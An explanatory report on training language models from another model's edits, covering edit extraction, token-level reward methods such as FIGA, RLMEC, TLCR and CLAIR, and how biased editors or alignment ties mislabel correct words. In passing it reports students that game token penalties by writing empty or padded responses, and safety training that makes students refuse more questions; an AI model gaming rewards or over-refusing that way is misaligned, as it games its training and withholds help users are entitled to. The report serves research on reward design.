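# Whose Preferences Train a Model When Another Model's Edits Mark Its Errors

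## What does it mean to learn from another model's edits?

Learning from edits is a way of training a language model in which a second model revises a piece of writing, and the training program treats the differences between the two versions as signs of what was wrong with the original. The original text is the draft. The model that revises it is the editor model, and the model that learns from the edits, which has often written the draft itself, is the student model. Edits are more precise than most feedback because they point to particular words instead of grading a whole response. It is harder to determine whether those words were mistakes, and by whose standard. For example, "The committee have decided" is acceptable in British English, but an editor model may well change "have" to "has", and the student model then learns to treat "have" as an error.

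### Tokens, preferences and scores

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a unit that is usually a word or part of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

P(The committee have decided) = P(The) × P(committee | The) × P(have | The committee) × P(decided | The committee have)

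Training adjusts the model's parameters so that some of these probabilities rise and others fall. Whatever form the feedback takes, the training program must convert it into a signal that raises or lowers the probability of individual tokens, in this case "have" after "The committee".

The best-known form of feedback is a person's choice between two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method. Developers first train the student model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict those choices by giving each response a single score. If response A scores a and response B scores b, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and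 a two-point lead gives 88%. Finally, the student model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely.

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have handed much of the work to language models. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs about a dollar or more, while the same judgement from a model costs less than a cent. An early large example was Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model chose between pairs of answers according to written principles. It also revised answers to fit those principles, and the developers then trained on the whole revised answers as examples to imitate, without singling out the words that had changed.

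Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but low in bias, while model-made data is low in noise but high in bias. For example, a hundred readers from London and Chicago would disagree about the verb in "The committee have decided", and their data would show the disagreement. A single editor model might change "have" to "has" every time, and its data would then show no disagreement.

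### One score for many words

A single score for a whole response gives little information about which words earned it. In the formal description in *S2T-RLHF* (2026), the reward is zero at every token except the last, which receives the full score, and under the usual settings that score then affects every earlier token. *S2T-RLHF* argues that the updates therefore distinguish poorly between individual decisions. Models can still learn from such scores. Over many thousands of responses, a token that keeps appearing in bad ones will tend to lose probability, and the method has produced widely used chatbots. But it is an inefficient way to find a fault, and it may never separate a rare fault from the words around it.

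Scoring only the final answer to a mathematics problem has the same defect. Ye, Deng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Edit, Don't Imitate* that an incorrect solution is rarely wrong throughout, and that the error is often in a few spans, such as one that misreads a label on a diagram. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem for human judges in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, where they point out that two long responses are hard to compare when each is good in some parts and bad in others.

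An edit seems to show which parts of a response are wrong, which a single score cannot do. Xu and colleagues give the example of a response that names oxygen, silicon and iron as the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The revision replaces iron with aluminium and rewrites the later sentence about iron. A low score for the whole response would count against "oxygen" as much as "iron", but the edit distinguishes the correct word from the wrong one.

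Inferring errors from a model's edits assumes both that the editor changed everything that was wrong and that it changed nothing that was right. Developers try to ensure the second by asking for a minimal edit, a revision meant to change only what is wrong. That assumption holds well enough in the iron example but fails in the committee example.

### From draft to reward

Suppose the student model has written "The committee have decided" in a longer response, and the developers pass the draft to the editor model with an instruction. Xu and colleagues asked Claude-2, an Anthropic model, to make minimal changes that would produce a "more helpful response" and to leave most of the text as it was. Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Distillation*, told their editor that a student had answered a problem incorrectly and asked it to keep the student's approach and wording, "changing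 ONLY what is needed to make it correct". The first request invites improvement, which has no natural stopping point, while the second asks for a repair. Neither mentions dialect, but in this example the editor changes the sentence to "The committee has decided".

In the next step, called edit extraction, a program aligns the draft with its revision and lists what the editor inserted, deleted or substituted. In an example from Deshmukh and colleagues, if the draft is ABCD and the revision is AXCZ, then B and D form the mistake and X and Z form the fix. In the committee sentence, three words match and one differs, so "have" is the mistake and "has" is the fix. The program only detects differences, so it works without any knowledge of grammar.

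Because of that indifference, the comparison can mark an odd part of the draft as wrong even when the edit is plainly right. In one of their examples, people throw coins worth 225 cents into a pond and somebody takes a quarter out. The draft omits the subtraction, so the editor adds the missing line and changes the final answer from 225 to 200. The comparison marks only the final answer in the draft, although the error was a step that the student never wrote.

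The program uses the list of differences to give each token an edit-derived label of good, bad or neutral, depending on whether the edit changed it. "Have" is labeled bad, while "The", "committee" and "decided" are labeled good or neutral, depending on the method. Developers can then apply the labels to the student model directly, as Deshmukh and colleagues do, or first train a reward model that scores each token, as Xu and colleagues do. A reward model can also score text that no editor has seen. After training on enough edits like this one, it could well give low scores to "have" in "the team have" and "the government have" too. With either method, the student model becomes less likely to write a plural verb after a noun like "committee".

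Linguapress' *collective nouns*, a guide for learners of English, accepts both "has decided" and "have decided" in British usage, with a slight difference in meaning. "Has decided" suggests a unanimous decision, while "have decided" suggests that the members, or most of them, each made up their own minds. A writing handbook from Macmillan gives the singular as the usual American choice and warns writers with an international audience that British practice differs. So the label marked "have" as an error, although the edit moved the sentence from one standard dialect to another, perhaps with a small change of meaning.

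Xu and colleagues state that their method assumes "the edits inherently improve a response". When a problem has a checkable answer, developers can test part of that assumption. Deshmukh and colleagues ran every revision through an automatic grader and discarded those that still failed. But such a grader checks the revised answer as a whole, so a revision that corrected a sum and also changed "have" to "has" would pass, and both changes would become labels. There is no grader for a sentence about a committee's decision, so the editor's opinion is the only evidence that anything was wrong with it.

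### Two fields with the same problem

Deriving error labels from edits is much older than this kind of training. *Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Qorib and colleagues, 2022) describes its field as the automatic detection and correction of errors in text, much of it written by language learners. For the competition described in *The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, professional English instructors in Singapore corrected student essays by hand, recording the start and end of each faulty span, its type and its replacement. The organisers then mapped these annotations onto word tokens. Other collections contain only pairs of original and corrected sentences, so researchers must infer the edits, and *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) notes that the way they divide text into words then affects what counts as an edit. ERRANT, a widely used program, infers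 edits in English and sorts each into one of 25 main types. *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection* (2022) used ERRANT's tag for subject–verb agreement replacements, such as "have" to "has", to pick out 1,936 training sentences. The field also distinguishes minimal edits from fluency edits, which rewrite acceptable text to make it read better. Given "I want explain to you", a minimal edit inserts the missing "to", while a fluency edit also replaces "explain to you" with "tell you about". Bryant and colleagues also describe a problem similar to the committee problem, since changing "dreamed" to "dreamt" may be appropriate for British English but incorrect for American.

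The other field is translation post-editing, in which a translator corrects the output of a machine translation system. Researchers use the corrections to train programs that predict where a new translation will need attention. Blain, Fernandez and colleagues, who organised the 2018 *Shared Task* on quality estimation, aligned the machine's version with the translator's and tagged each of the machine's words OK or BAD. They also tagged each gap between words, as well as the start and end of the sentence, so that omissions could be recorded. A sentence of N words therefore carried 2N + 1 tags. The pond example has no such tags for omissions. Their alignment tool could recognise moved words, but they switched that function off, so a moved word appeared as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. As a result, a correct word in the wrong position was tagged BAD. In a separate task,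 the organisers had people mark faulty phrases directly, which may not give the same labels.

In both fields the editors were mostly people, often professionals, who followed guidelines that others could read and dispute. The newer training methods still compare the original text with the edited version, but another model makes the edits.

### What fixes a label

The instruction, the editor's judgement, the comparison algorithm and the training rule together produce the bad label on "have". Developers can change each one without changing the others, and fixing one will not correct a fault in another.

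The editor would probably have kept "have" if it had been told to preserve British usage. The wording of an instruction can matter a lot. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-8B two instructions for correcting the same English sentences. One was to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, and the other was to make minimal, precise edits without paraphrasing. Under the stricter instruction, the share of the model's edits that matched those of human annotators rose from 45% to 56%, but the share of the annotators' corrections that the model made fell from 47% to 28%. The model changed less text that was already acceptable, but it also missed more real errors. This is a tradeoff for training, because labels that mark a word as bad become more trustworthy, while an untouched word becomes weaker evidence that the word was right.

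An instruction never covers every case, so the editor has to use its judgement for the rest. It can't tell from four words whether their author is British or wants to stress the individual members of a group. Even a clear error can be corrected in more than one way. Bryant and colleagues give the example "this books", which an editor can change to "this book" or "these books". Both are valid corrections, meaning that competent readers would accept them as fixing the draft, but the first labels "books" as bad and the second labels "this" as bad.

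The comparison algorithm determines how much of the original text is marked as an error. In the committee edit, a word-level comparison marks all of "have" as replaced, while a character-level comparison marks only "ve". If the editor had written "The committee has reached a decision", the program would also have to determine which new words, if any, replaced "decided", and different programs could give different results.

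The training rule then determines what the labels do. It may lower the probability of "have", raise that of "has", or do both, and it may either ignore the untouched words or reward them as approved. Ye and colleagues do without a written revision. Their editor reads an incorrect response under a minimal-edit instruction and assigns probabilities to the tokens already there. Training acts on the roughly 2% of tokens to which the editor assigns a lower probability than the student does. Under such a rule, the student could learn to avoid "have" without any model writing "has".

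## How do training methods turn edits into token rewards?

After a program lists the edits in a draft, developers need a rule that sets each token's reward or penalty. Researchers tried several such rules between 2023 and early 2025. They used model edits partly because they lacked other data. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that most preference datasets compare whole responses and that token-level annotations are scarce.

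### Raising one word and lowering another

The simplest approach builds the labels into the student model's training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. *Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, FIGA. The student was Alpaca-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, and the editor was OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which revised the student's weaker answers. A program then computed the Levenshtein distance between each draft and its revision, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The calculation also shows which tokens those operations affect.

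Each token's weight in the loss depends on what happened to it. A token that the editor inserted, or substituted for another, has weight 1. A token that the editor deleted or replaced has weight 0.5 with the opposite sign, and an unchanged token has weight 0. For the committee sentence, this gives:

loss = −1 × log P(has | The committee) + 0.5 × log P(have | The committee)

Making "has" more likely reduces the first term, and making "have" less likely reduces the second. "Decided" contributes to neither term. The method uses no reinforcement learning, and no reward model scores the tokens.

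Guo and colleagues applied the penalty only to removed tokens whose negative log-probability was below 0.6, which means the student had assigned them a probability of at least 55%. A student that writes "have" with a probability of 60% would receive the penalty, while one that writes it with a probability of 40% would not. This filter focuses the penalty on the word choices the student favors most strongly, which for a British-sounding student would include the plural verb.

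FIGA raised the student's average score on seven measures from 31.7 to 34.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model reached 33.1 and used 85,000 training examples, while FIGA used 17,000. The average is a rough guide, because it mixes accuracy percentages with a reward model's score multiplied by ten. A variant with no penalty for removed tokens still averaged 34.2, so most of the gain came from the words the editor added. When Guo and colleagues dropped the filter and penalised every removed token, the average fell to 28.1, lower than before training.

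One likely reason is that many of the removed words were acceptable. Guo and colleagues wanted minor revisions, but the average revision took 39 edit operations, about half the 76 that separated the draft from a good reference answer. The penalty's formula may also contribute, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability nears zero, so training can keep reducing the loss by suppressing a word that is already unlikely. Guo and colleagues cite earlier reports that training on negative examples is unstable.

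They also tried asking ChatGPT to rate how much each token affected the quality of the answer. With no penalty in either version, training on those ratings averaged 31.4, compared with 34.2 for training on the edits. At least in this test, ChatGPT's edits were a better guide to the important tokens than its ratings.

### A reward model that can rewrite

FIGA needs a revision for every draft it trains on. RLMEC, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, instead teaches a reward model to edit. They collected the student's wrong solutions to mathematics problems and general questions. For each one, Claude 2 found the first wrong step and rewrote the solution with as few changes as possible. They then trained the reward model to do both tasks.

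To score a new solution, the reward model takes it and the correct one as input and assigns a probability to each token that the student wrote. The probability should be high for tokens that belong in the corrected version and low for tokens that need replacing. Each token's reward is its probability minus 0.5, limited to between −0.1 and 0 if the solution is wrong and between 0 and 0.5 if it is correct.

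Suppose a wrong solution contains an incorrect sum and the phrase "the committee have", and the reward model assigns a probability of 0.2 to each of two tokens, the wrong number and "have". Subtracting 0.5 gives −0.3, which the limit raises to −0.1, so both tokens receive the same penalty. In a correct solution, "have" would receive a reward of 0. The check on the final answer therefore prevents penalties for acceptable wording only when the student has solved the problem.

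RLMEC uses Levenshtein distance in a separate part of training, where the student learns to imitate the rewritten solution. This part gives full weight to tokens that the rewriting inserted or replaced, and less to the others. Reinforcement learning and imitation together raised average accuracy on the general questions from 58.9% to 62.1% for a 7-billion-parameter student and from 64.7% to 68.6% for a 13-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.2% for the smaller student and from 41.0% to 44.3% for the larger. Standard reinforcement learning, which gives one score per response, made both students worse in both subjects, though sometimes only slightly.

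Most of the benefit seems to have come from imitation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the larger student scored 58.2% with the full method, 58.4% without the token-level rewards, and 7.4% without imitation. On three other test sets, the token rewards added a little under one percentage point. RLMEC therefore agrees with FIGA that students learn more from the inserted text than from the penalties. But when Chen and colleagues ran FIGA on the general questions, the smaller student's accuracy fell from 58.9% to 54.9% and the larger one's from 64.7% to 55.2%.

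### Comparing a draft with its revision

Xu and colleagues turned Claude-2's edits into a reward model by another route. They treated each revision as the winner of a comparison with its own draft, and applied the usual formula for preferences, which depends on the difference between the two scores. A response's score was the average of the rewards of its tokens. "The committee has decided" and "The committee have decided" have four words each, which can stand for four tokens. If the three shared words earn the same reward in both versions, they cancel out, and the revision's lead is:

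(reward of "has" − reward of "have") / 4

A four-point gap between the rewards for the two verbs gives the revision a one-point lead, and so a 73% chance of winning. In a 400-token response, the same gap gives it a lead of only 0.01 points and a chance barely above 50%. To predict the revision's win as strongly in a long response as in a short one, the reward model would need a much wider gap between the same two verbs.

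The shared words cancel out exactly only when the two versions are equally long. If the revision is longer, its average spreads the shared words over more tokens, and training slightly lowers the rewards of these unedited words. If the revision is shorter, training raises them. Even with equal lengths, the comparison determines only differences in reward. It does not set an unchanged word's reward to zero, yet the later reinforcement learning uses that reward directly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rigorously prove that their reward allocation works. In their tests, most of the improvement came with the edited pairs, and scoring tokens separately added little.

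### A reward between −1 and 1

*TLCR* (2024), whose title stands for token-level continuous reward, gives unchanged words an explicit value. Its editor is GPT-4, which revises the losing response from a pair that people have already compared. A program finds the changed tokens by Levenshtein distance and labels both versions:

- A draft token is negative if the editor deleted or substituted it, and otherwise neutral.
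- A revision token is positive if the editor inserted it or substituted it for another, and otherwise neutral.

Sometimes several sets of edits are equally short, and the program's choice between them then affects the labels.

The labels train a discriminator, a model that reads a token with the text before it and produces a number D between 0 and 1. The target p is 1 for a positive token, 0 for a negative one and 0.5 for a neutral one. Training minimises the cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between D and its target:

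loss = −p log D − (1 − p) log(1 − D)

During reinforcement learning, each token the student writes earns the reward r = 2D − 1, which is +1 when D is 1, zero when D is 0.5, and −1 when D is 0. *TLCR* criticises fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 for ignoring "varying degrees of preference". The sliding scale did better than fixed rewards in the paper's tests.

### What the reward estimates

*TLCR* does not derive what its reward equals when the discriminator has learned its task perfectly. The derivation below is this report's own.

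Take one token in one context, such as "have" after "The committee", and pool every draft and revision in which it appears there. Let P(positive), P(negative) and P(neutral) be the shares of those appearances with each label. The mean label is then:

m = P(positive) + 0.5 × P(neutral)

The average loss over the pool is −m log D − (1 − m) log(1 − D). Its slope with respect to D is −m/D + (1 − m)/(1 − D), which equals zero when D = m. The best possible discriminator therefore outputs the mean label, and the reward is 2 × P(positive) + P(neutral) − 1. Since the three shares add up to 1, this simplifies to:

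r = P(positive) − P(negative)

The reward estimates how often the editor inserts a token in a given context, minus how often the editor removes it.

Suppose that 100 drafts say "The committee have decided" and the editor changes "have" to "has" in 80 of them. The drafts supply 80 negative cases of "have" and 20 neutral ones. The 20 unchanged sentences appear again among the revisions, adding 20 more neutral cases. The pool for "have" therefore holds 80 negative and 40 neutral cases, so D is 20/120, or about 0.17, and r is −80/120, or about −0.67. "Has" appears only in the 80 revised sentences, always as a positive case, so its reward is +1.

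More generally, if the editor changes a share q of the cases of "have" and never inserts the word, the reward is −q/(2 − q). That gives −0.05 when the editor changes 10% of cases, −0.33 at 50%, and −1 at 100%. The penalty grows faster as q rises because an untouched word counts twice, once in the draft and once in the revision. The fixed version of the method treats a token as neutral only when D lies between about 0.4 and 0.6, so "have" would receive the full penalty of −1 as soon as the editor changed more than a third of cases.

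The reward also depends on what the drafts happen to contain. If another 50 drafts had already said "The committee has decided" and the editor had left them alone, they would add 100 neutral cases of "has". The reward for "has" would drop from +1 to 80/180, or about 0.44, even though the editor still treated both verbs the same way as before.

The reward also doesn't measure how serious an error is. If the editor notices a dangerous drug dose only half the time, the wrong number earns −0.33, half the penalty for the British verb. Frequency can reflect strength of preference when the judgements come from many people, since people agree more readily about bad mistakes than about small ones. With a single editor model, a high frequency may show only that the model makes the same edit habitually.

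The formula describes what training aims at, but in practice the discriminator will not match these figures exactly. Long contexts rarely repeat word for word, so it must generalise from similar ones, and training never reaches the minimum. Scoring can go wrong, as in an example from *TLCR* where the discriminator scored "samosa" favourably and "samoosa" unfavourably. *TLCR* puts this down to an apparent spelling error, but "samoosa" is a common spelling in South Africa.

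### An editor learned from choices between responses

A reward model can also learn to revise responses without an editor model. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (AAAI 2025), Zhou, Ji and colleagues used ordinary preference pairs to train a reward model to output the chosen response when given either the rejected response or the chosen one. People picked the chosen responses in two of the three datasets, and GPT-4 picked them in the third.

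When the student writes a new response, the reward model produces its own version. Each of the student's tokens earns +1 until the two versions first differ. From there on, the reward model predicts each token of the student's response from the tokens before it. A token that differs from the prediction earns −1, and one that matches earns 0. If the student writes "The committee have decided" and the reward model writes "The committee has decided", then "The" and "committee" each earn +1, "have" earns −1, and "decided" earns 0.

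The position of a difference therefore matters. If the reward model's version began "After a long meeting, the committee has decided", the student's first word would differ, and nothing in the sentence could receive a positive reward. Such differences are likely because the chosen and rejected responses are separate pieces of writing, which can differ in opening, order and tone as well as in whatever made one better.

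Even so, with GPT-4 as the judge, students trained this way won 76.9% of comparisons against students trained with an ordinary reward model, averaged over three tasks and two model sizes. The new method also had fewer side effects. When the larger student learned to summarise dialogues, the ordinary reward model made its summaries 12% longer, while the new method made them 1% shorter. In safety training, the ordinary reward model made students more likely to refuse questions, and their helpfulness scores fell much further than under the new method.

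Zhou and colleagues found that when the reward model could only subtract points, the smaller student wrote nothing 68.5% of the time and the larger one 86% of the time, since an empty response avoids every penalty. *TLCR* found a milder effect. Its student wrote shorter responses when it could earn only negative rewards and padded them when it could earn only positive ones. Token rewards add up over a response, so they influence its length even if every label is right.

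### Keeping the revision whole

Developers can train on a model's edits without labelling any tokens. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, CLAIR, in which GPT4-turbo revised responses by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each draft was paired with its revision, and the revision was treated as the preferred response. Training raised the probability of the whole revision and lowered that of the whole draft.

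Most of the training signal still falls on the changed words, because a version's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. Both versions begin with "The committee", so raising the probability of one version and lowering that of the other pushes those two words in opposite directions. At the start of training, these pushes are equal and cancel exactly. The remaining pushes make "has" more likely and "have" less likely, and make "decided" more likely after "has" and less likely after "have". After the first edit, the pushes on later words no longer cancel exactly, even where the words are identical, because their contexts differ.

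D'Oosterlinck and colleagues created 32,000 such pairs and tested the student on MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers, where it scored 41.5% before training. Of the 18 versions saved during training, the best gained 7.65 percentage points, and the average gain was 2.9. The researchers also made pairs in which GPT4-turbo answered each question from scratch instead of revising the student's draft. After training on these pairs with the same objective, even the best version of the student lost 1.7 points. A stronger model's writing was therefore not enough, and starting from the student's own draft helped.

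The gain also depended on the objective, a new one that explicitly raises the winner's probability. With direct preference optimisation, an older and widely used objective, the same revisions gained at most 0.55 points. On average, 1,108 single-character edits separated a draft from its revision, only 12% fewer than the 1,258 between two answers that the student had written independently. The size of the edits can therefore hardly explain the whole gain.

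Evidence is mixed on whether token labels work better than whole-response pairs. *TLCR* also tried GPT-4's revisions as whole-response pairs, which did worse than both its token rewards and the original human pairs. Xu and colleagues found that whole pairs gave most of the benefit. The experiments used different student models, editors and objectives, so they do not settle the question.

### What later methods kept

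Methods from 2026 still use local corrections but drop many of the other components of earlier methods. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses no negative labels and no reward model. The student model, Qwen3-32B, had to obey instructions about its reasoning, such as thinking in Chinese or avoiding commas. An editor found the first violation and replaced it, and the student continued from the corrected text until it broke the instruction again. Simple programs made some of these edits and GPT-5 made the others. The main training loss covered only the replacements, which averaged fewer than two tokens each, and a separate term kept the student close to its original behaviour elsewhere.

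Yakovleva and colleagues ran the cleanest test of whether focusing on the edited tokens helps. They trained one student on the full corrected texts and another on only the replacements in those texts. The first followed the instructions in 40% of cases and the second in 87%, up from 13% before training. Collecting fresh edits as the student improved raised the figure to 97%. Reinforcement learning with one score per response reached 64%. Imitating GPT-5's complete responses reached 92%, but lowered accuracy on a set of olympiad mathematics problems from 61% to 43%. Training with fresh edits lowered it only to 59%.

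These edits are also unusually trustworthy. A comma is plainly an error when the instruction forbids commas, but nobody had told the student in the committee example to write American English.

Other methods keep the reviser but drop the written comparison. Ye and colleagues' editor, described earlier, assigns probabilities to the student's tokens instead of rewriting them, much as RLMEC's reward model does. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) makes the student its own reviser. The model first learns from its own successful revisions. It then writes a response and rereads it after being told whether the final answer was right. The training signal for each token is the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigns it as writer and as reviser. If the writer gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reviser gives it 0.2, the difference is log 3, or about 1.1,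 and training makes that token less likely.

In wrong responses, only a few tokens had large gaps. In one example, these were in a faulty argument from symmetry, while the tokens of a sound alternative had gaps in the other direction. Average accuracy on mathematics and programming tests rose from 49.8% to 60.3% for one model and from 41.1% to 51.5% for another. However, the reviser's instructions also introduce preferences unrelated to errors. After a correct answer, He and colleagues prompt the reviser to rephrase the solution, and they observe that its rephrasings are usually shorter. The final model wrote about half as much as it had after the first stage of training.

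### Judging tokens by their consequences

Much recent work has replaced the editor's opinion with the outcome of the task. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a response caused its success or failure. Zhang defines a token's credit as the difference in expected outcome between using that token and using a stated alternative, with everything else held the same. By that standard, replacing "have" with "has" in a mathematics solution should earn almost no credit, because the answer stays the same, but an editing propensity could still give "have" −0.67. Zhang classes scores from judge models and reward models as proxies until someone checks them against such a comparison, and edit-derived labels belong in the same category.

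Several methods approximate the comparison by rerunning the student from an intermediate point. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the student finds the faulty step in its own failed solution, writes several new continuations from there, and learns from which ones succeed. *R³L* (2026) compares a failed attempt with a retry that shares its beginning. It learns only from the part where the two diverge, just as FIGA gives unchanged tokens no weight.

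*SAEPO* (2026) uses minimal edits to test a scoring method, not to produce labels. Qwen3-32B inserted a single error into 304 correct reasoning steps and corrected an error in 120 incorrect ones, and a separate pass of the same model confirmed each change. The experiment measured how often the student reached the right answer from the edited step. Inserting an error lowered this success rate in 95% of cases, and the average fell from 0.74 to 0.17. Correcting an error raised it in only 62% of cases, and the average rose from 0.15 to 0.32. So a correct repair can fail to raise the success rate, perhaps because other errors remain or the student makes new ones.

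A third group of methods uses the scoring system itself to find the important tokens. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) processes a finished response with and without the information its checker uses, such as a reference answer, and gives most of the credit to the tokens whose predictions change. In one example, a database query reads from a nonexistent table called "telefone", while the reference query uses "phone". *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) extracts token rewards from a model that scores reasoning steps and adds these rewards to the credit for the final result.

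Methods that depend on a correct answer are of little use for open-ended writing, because a sentence like "The committee have decided" has no correct answer to be checked against. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) trains on human preferences instead, but gives only one reward per sentence, at its end. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) weights each token by how strongly it affects a reward model's score for the whole response. When a response corrected "the Greek Empire" to "more accurately, Ancient Greece", "accurately" received a very high weight. Neither method needs an editor, but both depend on a reward model's preferences, and a reward model that had learned to prefer American usage could penalise "have" just as an editor with the same preference would.

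## Does the comparison algorithm affect which tokens are blamed?

Several equally short sets of edits can often turn the draft into the revision, and the bad labels can fall on different words depending on which set the algorithm extracts.

### Finding the edits

The extraction program first splits both texts into tokens, for which whole words can stand here. It then usually computes the Levenshtein distance by filling in a table. The entry D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of the draft and the first j words of the revision. Building up from nothing, or cutting down to nothing, takes one operation per word, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other entry follows from its neighbours:

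- If word i of the draft is the same as word j of the revision, D(i, j) = D(i−1, j−1).
- If the two words differ, D(i, j) = 1 + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1). These options delete the draft word, insert the revision word, and substitute one for the other.

The last entry is the distance between the whole texts. To list the edits, the program traces a path from that entry back to the start, moving at each step to a neighbouring entry that could have produced the current value.

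Suppose the student writes "She quickly left" and the editor changes it to "She left quickly". Both are good English. "She" matches, which leaves this table for the other two words:

| | (nothing) | left | quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **quickly** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **left** | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The 2 in the last cell could have come from any of its three neighbours, since each of them holds a 1. There are therefore three alignments, and each costs two operations:

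- Substitute both words, which marks "quickly" and "left" as bad.
- Delete "quickly" and insert it again after "left", which marks only "quickly".
- Insert "left" before "quickly" and delete the original "left", which marks only "left".

These alignments are tied on distance. *TLCR* takes its labels from this kind of alignment but gives no rule for breaking ties, so the label depends on the order in which the code checks the neighbours. If the editor makes this change every time, *TLCR*'s reward for "quickly" after "She" is −1 under the first two alignments and 0 under the third.

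A program that broke ties at random would add noise, which averages out over many drafts, and the reward for "quickly" would settle at about −0.67. But ordinary code checks its options in a fixed order, which produces a bias. When two neighbouring words are swapped, code that checks deletion first always marks the second word, and code that checks insertion first always marks the first. An editor that regularly moved adverbs behind their verbs would then teach the student to avoid either the adverb or the verb, depending on which option the program checks first.

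The problem is worse with repeated words. If the student writes "saw the the cat" and the editor removes one "the", deleting either copy takes one operation. The recurrence above works backwards and keeps a word whenever the two words it compares are equal, so it pairs the second "the" with the one in the revision and marks the first as bad. But a language model writes from left to right, so the first "the" was correct and the mistake was to write it again. Training would penalise the correct token every time and leave the faulty one alone.

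Many ties between equally short alignments don't change which tokens are blamed. For example, if the editor changes "The committee have decided" to "The committee has reached a decision", six alignments tie, differing only in which two of the four new words replace the old ones. All six mark "have" and "decided" as bad and the four new words as good, because FIGA and TLCR treat inserted and substituted words alike.

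### Lessons from error correction

Researchers in grammatical error correction ran into this problem when they scored correction systems against human annotations. *Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Dahlmeier and Ng, 2012) gives an example from the Helping Our Own competition. A system changed "feeds word into" to "feeds a word into", and the scoring program recorded this as inserting "a". The annotator had recorded the same correction as replacing "word" with "a word", so the program counted the system's edit as wrong even though the corrected sentences were identical. If these records were used as training labels, the program's record would mark no token in the draft as bad, while the annotator's would mark "word".

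Dahlmeier and Ng's scorer, MaxMatch or M2, keeps all the shortest alignments and lets neighbouring operations combine into longer edits, which may include up to two unchanged words. It then chooses the path that matches the most annotator edits. Dahlmeier and Ng rescored five teams from the competition, changing only how the program extracted the edits. The best team's valid edits rose from 141 to 155, and its F1 rose from 21.12 to 23.00. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of the system's edits that match the annotator's with the share of the annotator's edits that the system made. The third- and fourth-place teams switched positions.

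This solution needs an annotator's edits to match against, which developers who train on a model's revisions don't have. It also inflates systems' scores. *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, 2017), which introduced ERRANT, describes a case where one annotator records the change from "have eating" to "has eaten" as one edit and another records it as two. M2 always chooses the second annotator, because two correct edits count for more than one. When a system makes two mistakes close together, M2 may merge them into one. For the 12 systems in a 2014 competition, M2 gave scores that were the same as those from a fixed extraction or up to about four points higher.

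ERRANT instead fixes the alignment before any scoring begins, using a method from Felice, Bryant and Briscoe (2016), in *Automatic Extraction of Learner Errors in ESL Sentences Using Linguistically Enhanced Alignments*. Insertions and deletions still cost 1, but the cost of a substitution ranges from 0 to just under 2. It is the sum of three parts:

- 0.499 if the words have no root in common, as "met" and "meeting" do
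- up to 0.5 if they are different parts of speech
- up to 1 for differences in spelling

These uneven penalties often leave a single alignment with the lowest total. The method can also record a change of order as one operation, with a penalty of 1 when two words swap places. "Quickly left" to "left quickly" then has only one best alignment, since the others have higher penalties. But the edit covers both words, so a rule that marks every draft word inside an edit would mark both as bad, making the labels consistent but no more correct.

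The new alignments came closer to human ones. Felice and colleagues compared them with annotators' edits in four sets of learner essays, after trimming unchanged words from the ends of those edits. Plain Levenshtein alignment reached an F1 of 60 to 63, adding the linguistic costs raised it to 67 to 72, and rules for merging related operations raised it to 78 to 85. The trimming itself had added 5 to 15 points to the Levenshtein scores, because annotators drew edit boundaries inconsistently. When only "has" changed in "has eating", some marked both words as wrong and others marked just "has". This inconsistency is closer to noise than to bias, though it would still sometimes mislabel "eating".

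The edit extraction program for this method lets users switch back to plain Levenshtein alignment, or merge either all neighbouring changes or none. The same pair of sentences can therefore produce different lists of edits. This affects scores more than token labels, because two adjacent edits mark the same words as one combined edit. The labels change only when the combined edit includes an unchanged word.

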